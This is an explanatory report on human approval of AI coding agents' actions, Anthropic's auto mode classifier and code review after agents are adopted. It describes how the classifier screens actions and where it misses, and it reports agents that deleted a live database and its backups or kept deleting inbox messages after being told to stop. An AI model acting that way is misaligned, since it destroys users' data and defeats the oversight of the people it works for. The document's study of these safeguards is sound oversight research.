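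## Do people check the actions they approve?

People don't check actions closely once the prompts become routine. In the largest experiment on this question, paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time. People do much better when they expect danger, but an agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day, and nearly every request is harmless. Anthropic now has a classifier make most of these decisions by default. This probably makes a typical user safer, though it may not help someone who reads every prompt.

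### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor had hired for a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a custom-built environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the vendor was measuring.

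Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted the cases where only one of the two objected, which gives this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to auto mode. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode alone.

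Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of all permission prompts, so late in a session the testers refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than users refuse ordinary ones. Someone who switches from manual approval to full auto-approve at that point, as many experienced users do, may lose very little protection.

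Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely than careful ones to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

The main reason to doubt the 13.6% is that the testers were working on a practice project. A tester who approves the deletion of someone else's dummy database loses nothing, and may assume that a test environment is safe. The hotel's developer would have more reason to read a command that could erase real bookings. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Real dangers are also often less obvious.

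The classifier probably also did better because the danger was obvious. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so false alarms matter as much as catches. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, but in an earlier test on its employees' ordinary work, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of actions, so it doesn't succeed by blocking everything.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results to justify making auto mode the default. On his weblog (2026), the programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about resisting attacks.

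### When people expect danger

The testers' failure doesn't seem to come from ignorance. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, and players knew that some were. Across 409,000 decisions, they missed one threat in three, but only 12% of the obviously destructive commands. People who choose to play a security game may know more about security than the testers, but the gap between the players' 12% and the testers' 86% is very large.

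The players were so suspicious that they refused 45% of requests to delete old build files, which is a routine task. A developer who was that suspicious all day would keep stopping the agent for no reason.

People without a software background also catch a fair number of unwanted actions when these are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of these seven. However, 30 of 34 people allowed one of them, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because it seemed useful. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68%.

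In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions run and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. This group blocked only 53.9% of the unwanted actions, though it should have done better if fewer prompts made people more alert. Perhaps participants assumed that the model had already screened the actions they were shown. Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes may also be too few to cause fatigue.

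A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Users who choose to decide each case can therefore be no better protected than users who approve by habit.

### Why people read a plan but not the fiftieth prompt

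Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because if one in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

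Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. As of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as one that let the agent run any Python program. Since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, a user with this rule has approved nearly everything in advance. The share of users with shell rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

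A plan is easier to check carefully because it usually comes once, before the work begins, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. The hotel's developer can quickly see that converting every existing booking is too much for a date bug. Developers also care mostly about the agent's direction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, while 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

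*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval methods in use and finds that plans and previews of changed lines give the reviewer the most information. Most permission prompts in practice show only the raw command, which gives the least. If the command runs a script, the developer may have to open the script to judge it, and few people will still do that by the fiftieth prompt.

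Researchers noticed the same habits long before coding agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2010 to 2013 which found that few people read or understood the permission screens for new apps, that people tended to accept consent boxes that looked familiar, and that the design of a warning strongly affected whether it worked.

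Hossain and colleagues tested how much the design of an approval prompt matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and gave each person 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. A typical harmful request was to send an approved contact a file containing records the user had said to keep private.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
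|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped more than showing a full log, but this is uncertain because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points and its interval includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, in a short session where half the requests were harmful.

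Better prompts also take longer to read. Suppose the hotel's developer answers 50 a day, at 33 seconds each, and one in a thousand is harmful. The developer would spend almost 28 minutes a day reading prompts and would see a harmful one about once every 20 working days, after more than nine hours of reading. That time would be worthwhile if the harmful command would have erased every booking, but not if it would have deleted a temporary file.

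A sensible compromise is to read only the prompts for actions that could do real damage, and many developers say they do this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This works only if developers notice which prompts are risky, and the testers' results suggest that people can stop noticing.

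### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In the same survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. This is the most direct evidence that experience with agents weakens checking, although it relies on people remembering how careful they used to be. People probably overstate their care, since nearly half of these respondents called themselves careful readers, while only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command.

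Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 to test whether those who review code carefully also approve actions carefully. The survey covered seven types of action, including reading sensitive files, changing live systems and running destructive commands. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review.

The figure was 61% among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to approve, without checking, four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

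The 61% includes anyone who often approved even one of seven types of action without close review, such as a developer who lets the agent look things up online but reads every command that deletes something. For individual types, the share of all respondents who did this ranged from 21% for sensitive files to 36% for the internet and connected tools. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving without close review can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. They didn't ask about standing rules, which can remove the approval prompt altogether.

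How much autonomy an agent gets seems to depend more on the developer than on the activity. Respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents from 1 to 5 for 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. For example, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing and 39% did so in security and compliance, although mistakes in security work can be much more serious.

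The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in how each developer's ratings vary by activity. One developer may trust an agent with tests but not documentation, and another may do the opposite. Both would be adjusting to the activity, but their choices would cancel out in the average. The survey therefore shows only that developers don't agree on which activities to give an agent more freedom in, not that they ignore the activity.

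Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who grant more autonomy make up for it with closer approval or stronger safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type, people who gave the agent more autonomy in the activity also more often approved that type of action without close review. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards was statistically significant, though a survey of this size could miss weak relationships.

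Developers who knew about the risks tended to check less. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more casually.

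These answers are self-reported and come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether giving an agent more autonomy makes people careless. The sample also isn't representative. Almost two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspected bots and people who answered too quickly.

### How auto mode decides

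Auto mode sends only some actions to its classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, the agent can read and search files without this check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since developers can review and undo those edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and anything that reaches the network. In the date fix, the agent's three edits would skip the classifier, but the command to refill the test database and the two test runs would be checked unless a narrow rule already allowed them.

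The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking but still lets most actions through, and a slower check reasons about the actions the filter flags. When Anthropic tried this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, the filter wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

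The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't influence the classifier toward a bad decision. But these omissions also hide useful facts. If a settings file had mistakenly pointed the hotel's test command at the live database, the command might still have looked routine. A developer reading the approval prompt would have seen the same command and probably missed the problem too.

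Auto mode did worse on real mistakes than on the experiment's obvious ones. In March, its classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted while working for Anthropic's employees. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, partly with help from the safety lab Apollo Research, so the figure may now be lower.

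In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that when requests didn't state their limits, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond them.

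In March, Anthropic said auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and was arguably a step backwards for people who approved every action carefully. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it compared auto mode with typical reviewers rather than careful ones. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems.

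Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Auto mode suspends the broad rules that would let commands skip the classifier.

The new default's effect on a user's safety depends on what that user did before. Users who clicked through every prompt, or had allowed all Python programs, now have a check that usually works, but those who read every command carefully may lose protection by accepting the default. Users who had already chosen another default, including no checks at all, keep it unless they agree to switch.

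### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The model identified serious harm from actions the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

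This comparison involves real projects, unlike the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so its users may have been more cautious or worked on safer tasks. In the experiment, the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so differences between users or projects couldn't affect the result.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose manual approval and auto mode each had 100,000 sessions and 63 cases of serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe, even though both modes led to the same number of harmful cases. If the systems flagged fewer harmless sessions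 in auto mode than in manual approval, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest.

"Manual approval" may also include actions that nobody saw. Nearly half of command-line users had broad standing approval rules, so some of the harm in manual sessions could have come from commands that ran without a prompt. That would still be a reason to prefer auto mode, but it wouldn't show that people had looked at a harmful command and approved it.

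### A deletion that took nine seconds

The Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's live database and backups with a single call, in nine seconds. Hossain's volunteers typically took 16 seconds to answer even the simplest prompt, so a developer watching the agent would probably not have understood the call in time to stop it. Experienced users who let an agent run and interrupt it when something goes wrong have little protection against an action this fast.

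A permission prompt would have held the call until someone answered. But if that person was no more alert than Anthropic's testers, the chance of a refusal would have been about one in seven, or one in twenty after a long run of prompts. A refusal might have been more likely if the prompt had said that the call would delete the live database and all its backups, instead of showing only the command. Claude Code's auto mode has rules meant to block irreversible deletions like this, but the company was using Cursor.

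Telling an agent to ask first isn't a dependable safeguard either. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. A permission setting can block an action even when the agent ignores instructions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear (some cases involved both). These reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because people rarely write about sessions where nothing went wrong.

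A delay on deletions, like the 48-hour delay that the cloud provider Railway extended after the PocketOS case, works even if nobody reads the approval prompt. So does giving the agent a password that doesn't allow it to delete backups. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 answers they analyzed, developers asked for more reliable agents, while only 19% of the answers mentioned limiting or undoing the damage from mistakes.

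## Can code review keep up with the code agents write?

Code review hasn't kept up so far, at least inside companies. After a firm adopts coding agents, its developers write much more code, but each change takes about 50% longer to get through review, and the amount of finished work grows far less than the amount of code. The reason is less clear. Reviewers may have more to read, the drafts may be worse, or companies may have tightened their rules for AI-written code.

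### How much of the extra code reaches users

Demirer and colleagues estimated how much more developers produce after adopting AI tools, at each step from lines of code to releases. Their May 2026 paper covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimates that autonomous agents raised commits by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. A revised version covers more than 500,000 developers, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article. The revision raised the estimates to 240% for commits and 80% for projects, but the estimate for releases stayed at 30%.

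The May version gives a fuller breakdown of the combined effect of autocomplete, sync agents and async agents.

| Weekly output per developer | Compared with before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Earlier tools also increased the amount of code much more than the number of releases. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while sync agents raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

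Estimates like these can easily be wrong, because people tend to try a new tool when they have a lot of work. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request at the same time the previous year and had been similarly active in the weeks before it. They used the previous year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. As a check, they applied the same method to two tools that don't involve AI and found very small effects, so busy periods alone probably don't explain the results.

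The percentages are averages across developers, so they don't measure growth in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their increases are 100% and 10%. The average increase is 55%, but together they make only about 11% more commits. Less active developers had larger percentage gains in the study, so total output probably grew by less than the table suggests.

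The figure for releases also comes from a much smaller group. Demirer and colleagues had to leave out developers who had made no releases before adopting the tool, since a percentage change from zero is undefined. For GitHub's async agent, that left 7,335 of 57,377 developers. Some of the drop between commits and releases could therefore be due to the difference between the two groups.

A release can also contain any amount of new code, so a team that publishes a new version every two weeks may put twice as much into each one without changing its release count. Quartz also points out that code written today may ship weeks or months later, so part of the gap may close by itself.

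The study also doesn't show that code review holds back releases. Demirer and colleagues counted only commits on a project's main branch, which had already passed review or, as is common in one-person projects, never needed it. The delay between these commits and a release must come from something else, such as testing, deciding what to include or finding anything worth releasing.

App stores provide a check on whether releases understate the benefit. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't grown on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps now fails to attract even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users need more time to discover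 them.

### Why doubling the code adds only a fifth to output

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. For example, files combine lines of code with the work of fitting them together, and pull requests combine commits with the work of integrating them.

The key number is the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is high, more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. If it is zero, the scarcer input limits output, and any surplus of the other is wasted. Demirer and colleagues find that an elasticity of 0.25 fits their results, which means code is a poor substitute for human effort.

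A single stage with equal weights shows what this implies. If *X* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort at the next stage, the output is

*Y* = (0.5*X*^−3 + 0.5*H*^−3)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. When *X* and *H* are both 1, so is *Y*. If an agent doubles the code and human effort stays the same, the output is

(0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21,

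an increase of 21%. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and the output is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. The first doubling therefore delivers most of the gain that any amount of code could bring. After that doubling, another 10% of code would raise output by about 1%, while another 10% of human effort would raise it by about 9%.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Gain from twice the code | Gain from unlimited code |
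|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | No limit |

Gains shrink further with every stage. If the 21% gain feeds into another stage of the same kind, where human effort is also fixed, 9% remains, and after a third stage 4% remains. A tool that helps at a late stage can therefore add more to final output than one that helps equally at an early stage. In the model, this is why agents that open pull requests increase releases more than autocomplete does.

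The model holds human effort at the later stages constant, but in practice people can move to where the work is. If the hotel's developers doubled their code and also spent 20% more effort reviewing it, output would rise by 42% instead of 21%. The elasticity estimate also depends on accurate measurements. If teams are putting more into each release, the true loss between coding and shipping is smaller, and the elasticity is higher than 0.25.

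### What happens to reviews when a firm adopts agents

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured code review directly. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work by combining code repositories, task lists and calendars. The paper's August version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

Chen and Stratton estimate the effects of AI tools by comparing firms that adopted them at different times, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. If one firm adopts agents in March and a similar firm in September, the second firm's record from March to September shows roughly what would have happened at the first firm without agents. This works only if the two firms would otherwise have changed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that much of the difference in timing comes from security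 checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. A firm that adopts early because it has an unusually ambitious year ahead would still distort the comparison.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they average over everyone at the firm, including people who rarely use the agent.

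Finished work didn't increase significantly. Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a task-management program. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in use. This is a better measure than the number of releases, because it would rise even if firms put the extra work into larger releases. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues could have become larger, so Chen and Stratton also trained a model to predict how long each one would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

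Pipeline Mag reports from the same version that the average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests in which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

These figures help explain how a firm can write much more code without finishing much more work. Suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month. Reviewers returned 13 for changes and accepted the other 87 as they were. With agents, the firm opens 123 and reviewers return about 31, so about 92 pass without changes, only 6% more than before. Firms presumably merge most of the returned pull requests eventually, but only after someone has corrected them and a reviewer has checked them again.

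### Too much code, worse drafts or stricter rules?

A larger volume of code could produce the longer review times even if every draft were as good as before. Say a reviewer can handle ten changes a day and six arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, where changes arrive at random, the average time from submission to approval is one day divided by the spare capacity:

1 / (10 − 6) = 0.25 days.

If 23% more changes arrive, or about 7.4 a day, the average rises to 1 / (10 − 7.4) = 0.38 days. That is roughly 50% longer, although the reviewer spends no more time on each change. The match with the 49% comes from the numbers chosen here, but for any busy reviewer, waiting times grow much faster than the workload.

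Volume can't easily explain why reviewers return almost twice as large a share of pull requests. If anything, overloaded reviewers might be expected to wave more of them through. Nor did pull requests get significantly bigger in Chen and Stratton's data, so reviewers weren't finding more faults simply because each one contained more code. (Jellyfish did find in separate research that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code on average.)

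Worse drafts would explain the returned pull requests and much of the longer review time. Chen and Stratton allow for this by modeling AI's effect on both the amount of code and its quality. Pipeline Mag concludes that quality is the main problem, and that adding reviewers would therefore treat the wrong cause. But a bad draft isn't always the agent's fault. A developer who once reread their own code before submitting it may now submit the agent's work unread, leaving a colleague to be the first to notice an obvious mistake. The developer could fix this by reading the code first, without needing a better model.

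The rise in comments is weaker evidence of bad drafts than it looks, because AI review tools write comments too. Pipeline Mag reports that these tools write 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% increase includes those comments, a firm that used to get 100 comments now gets 135, about 31 from AI tools and 104 from people, so human reviewers would be commenting hardly more than before.

Stricter rules could explain both the longer waits and the extra corrections. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after AI-generated code caused outages, the engineer's company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code. Only one person could approve changes on the engineer's project, and that person looked at the engineer's work about once a week. Under such a rule, even perfect code could wait days for approval, and a senior reviewer might also ask for corrections that a peer would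 not.

However, only one of the 21 interviews provides direct evidence for stricter rules. Pipeline Mag considers it harder, though not impossible, to explain everything by company policy, because Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap between code and output in different data. Even this argument is weak, since the GitHub data don't isolate the effect of review. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) reports that reviews in open-source projects became faster whether or not a project used agents. The spread of agents therefore doesn't automatically lengthen reviews, and how a company organizes its reviews may matter a good deal.

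Volume and draft quality probably both contribute, but the published averages can't show how much each does. A firm could learn more by hiding from reviewers which changes an agent wrote. If reviewers still returned the agent's changes more often than people's, the agent's drafts would be worse. If they did so only when they knew an agent was involved, they would be holding AI code to a stricter standard.

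### Have newer agents eased the constraint?

The data in the August version end in March 2026, and agents improved considerably after that. Chen and Stratton released another version on November 14 with data up to August 2026. It covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) from Software Architektur im Stream, a German podcast about software design. The results below for the November version come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

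| Change after a firm adopts agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +14%, borderline significant |

In the longer series, developers submit even more code and each pull request takes even longer to approve, so reviews don't appear to be getting easier. But more work now seems to get finished. The estimated increase in resolved issues is above the top of the August version's range, though still less than a third of the increase in lines of code.

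We can't credit newer agents with all of this, because the set of firms changed between the versions and firms that adopted agents in 2025 have had longer to adjust. Each estimate also appears to average over the whole period since adoption, so if the latest agents made reviews much easier in the summer of 2026, a year of slower reviews before that could hide it.

In the November figures, the wait for a reviewer and the review itself each grew nearly 60% longer. A long wait suggests too many changes or too few people allowed to approve them, while a long review suggests that the changes need more work. But a review can last for days even if the reviewer spends only an hour on it, because the reviewer has to wait for the author to make corrections.

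Working time increased much less than elapsed time. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 43.4% more labor into review. If that figure is comparable with the 35.7% rise in pull requests, each pull request needed only about 6% more reviewing labor. Most of the delay would then be time when nobody was working on the change, making higher volume or rules about who may approve changes more likely explanations than worse drafts.

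Other company data point to a similar blockage. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* describes records of 28 million workflows from CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code automatically. They show a lot of activity on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, but flat or falling throughput on the main branch. The extra code seems to get stuck before the merge, though the cause could be failed tests as well as slow review.

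Jellyfish's *From Hype to Impact* draws a more optimistic conclusion from the company's customer records. Companies that used AI more had a shorter median cycle time, a measure of how long a change takes to complete. Jellyfish sells software that helps managers measure the effects of AI tools, so it has an interest in good news. More importantly, the report compares different companies, and those that use AI heavily may have been faster all along, whereas Chen and Stratton look at how the same firms changed after adoption. A median can also fall while the average rises, if small fixes go through faster but difficult changes wait much longer.

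### Can firms add reviewing capacity?

Firms have already moved people towards review. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found that the share of workers who do some reviewing rose by 14%. In the November version, they found that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labor spent on review rose. They found no significant effect on employment, so firms seem to be reassigning their existing engineers instead of hiring more.

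Reviewers need to know the code, which limits how far this can go. People who were already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. The hotel group could ask the developer of its loyalty scheme to review changes to the booking site, but that person would first have to learn how the site stores arrival dates. Woodruff concludes that a firm can't simply buy more reviewing capacity, because capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system.

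Nearly 80% of the firms had used an AI review tool by March 2026, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. They wrote 23.3% of all comments, so where they appeared, they left about twice as many comments as the average pull request receives in total. The comments help only if they save people work, and a reviewer who has to decide which of ten automated comments matter may spend more time than before.

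Low use isn't evidence that the tools don't work, because firms may have been trying them on a few projects and the figure predates the latest models. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the GitHub study's researchers expect AI to relieve the human bottlenecks as it improves. It could do so by writing code that needs less review or by taking over some of the later stages.

Chen and Stratton simulated how faster code review would affect software output. If review keeps improving at its current pace, output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Five-year projections from a model fitted to a few years of data are little better than guesses, and these also depend on coding continuing to get faster. Still, the gap between the two results shows why managers will want faster reviews.

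Developers can also send reviewers less to read. Woodruff recommends generating less code, limiting the size of each change and having authors review generated code themselves before anyone else sees it. *The Final Bottleneck* points out that delay is also a problem, since by the time a reviewer gets to a change, its author may no longer care about getting it merged.

Woodruff worries most that firms will set targets for approval time and meet them by having one model approve another's code. A manager's dashboard would show faster approvals, as it would if review had improved, and months could pass before a fault revealed that nobody had understood the code.

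## Do reviewers still read and understand the code they approve?

Many reviewers now approve code they understand only in outline. Reviews on GitHub have become faster and less detailed, but this also happened in projects with no visible agents, so agents may not be the cause. Delegating seems to weaken the knowledge a reviewer needs, at least when the material is new to them. Tests, AI reviewers, plans and risk rules can replace some of the reading, but each misses certain kinds of mistakes.

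### Reviews got faster even without agents

To test whether working with agents makes developers complacent, Awan followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews by 228 control developers, who worked in repositories with no agent activity, changed similarly. Awan therefore attributes the decline to wider changes in software development.

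Suppose reviewers in the projects with agents went from 4 comments per review to 3, while those in the control projects went from 4 to 3.1. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop of one comment to agents. Subtracting the control projects' drop of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 to attribute to agents.

This subtraction is misleading if the control developers were also using AI, since a developer can run an agent privately and submit its code under their own name. If a share *q* of the control group does this, and their reviewing changes as much as the open users' does, the comparison shows only 1 − *q* of the true effect. With 30% private use, it would still show 70%. If there were no wider trend, 90% of the control group would have to be using agents privately to produce the numbers in the example.

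Awan's control developers could easily have used AI privately on a smaller scale, since nobody had asked them to avoid it. In a pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings.

Another of Awan's results suggests that private use wasn't close to 90%. Pull request descriptions grew by 76.8% in the projects with agents, and the control group didn't show the same growth. Agents tend to write long descriptions, so if nearly all the control developers had used agents in the same way, their descriptions should have grown too. But someone who copies code from a chat assistant can still write a one-line description, so some kinds of private use could have gone unnoticed.

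Awan also found slightly more testing and no drop in coding effort, and concluded that developers aren't putting in less work. That conclusion is less certain, because agents may have written the extra tests and descriptions.

### Who reviews an agent's pull request?

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents received no review. Many projects review very little of anyone's work, though, and in the projects where the researchers could compare agents with people, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to get a review. The percentages below are recalculated from the paper's counts.

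| Share of all pull requests in the same projects | From agents | From people |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by people and AI | 24% | 14% |
| Reviewed only by people | 6% | 17% |

About 30% of agents' pull requests had at least one human reviewer, as did about 30% of people's. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% of those on people's. Excluding these and other automated commands, people wrote 43 comments per 100 pull requests from agents and 74 per 100 from people.

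These counts are a rough guide to how carefully people read the code. Duma and colleagues count "thanks" as human review but count "fix the date format", addressed to an agent, as steering, even though the second comment is much better evidence that someone has looked at the code.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers read the AI-generated code more closely, or just that it had more mistakes to correct.

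### Core and peripheral contributors

How thoroughly developers check an agent's work seems to depend partly on their role in the project. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied 6,819 accepted pull requests from Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor, with data up to August 2025. They scored developers by the share of a project's pull requests each had written or reviewed, and classed roughly the top fifth as core contributors and the rest as peripheral.

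Core contributors used agents mainly for testing and documentation, which made up 43% of their accepted agent pull requests. Peripheral contributors divided theirs almost equally between testing, documentation, bug fixes and new features, at 19–20% each. The typical developer in each group had two agent pull requests, but a few peripheral contributors had far more, which raised their group's average to six.

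| Accepted agent pull requests | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Median comments, where there was a review discussion | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Developer edited the agent's work | 28% | 24% |
| Merged with all automated checks passed | 51% | 43% |
| Merged with a failed check | 17% | 20% |
| Merged with no checks run | 11% | 19% |

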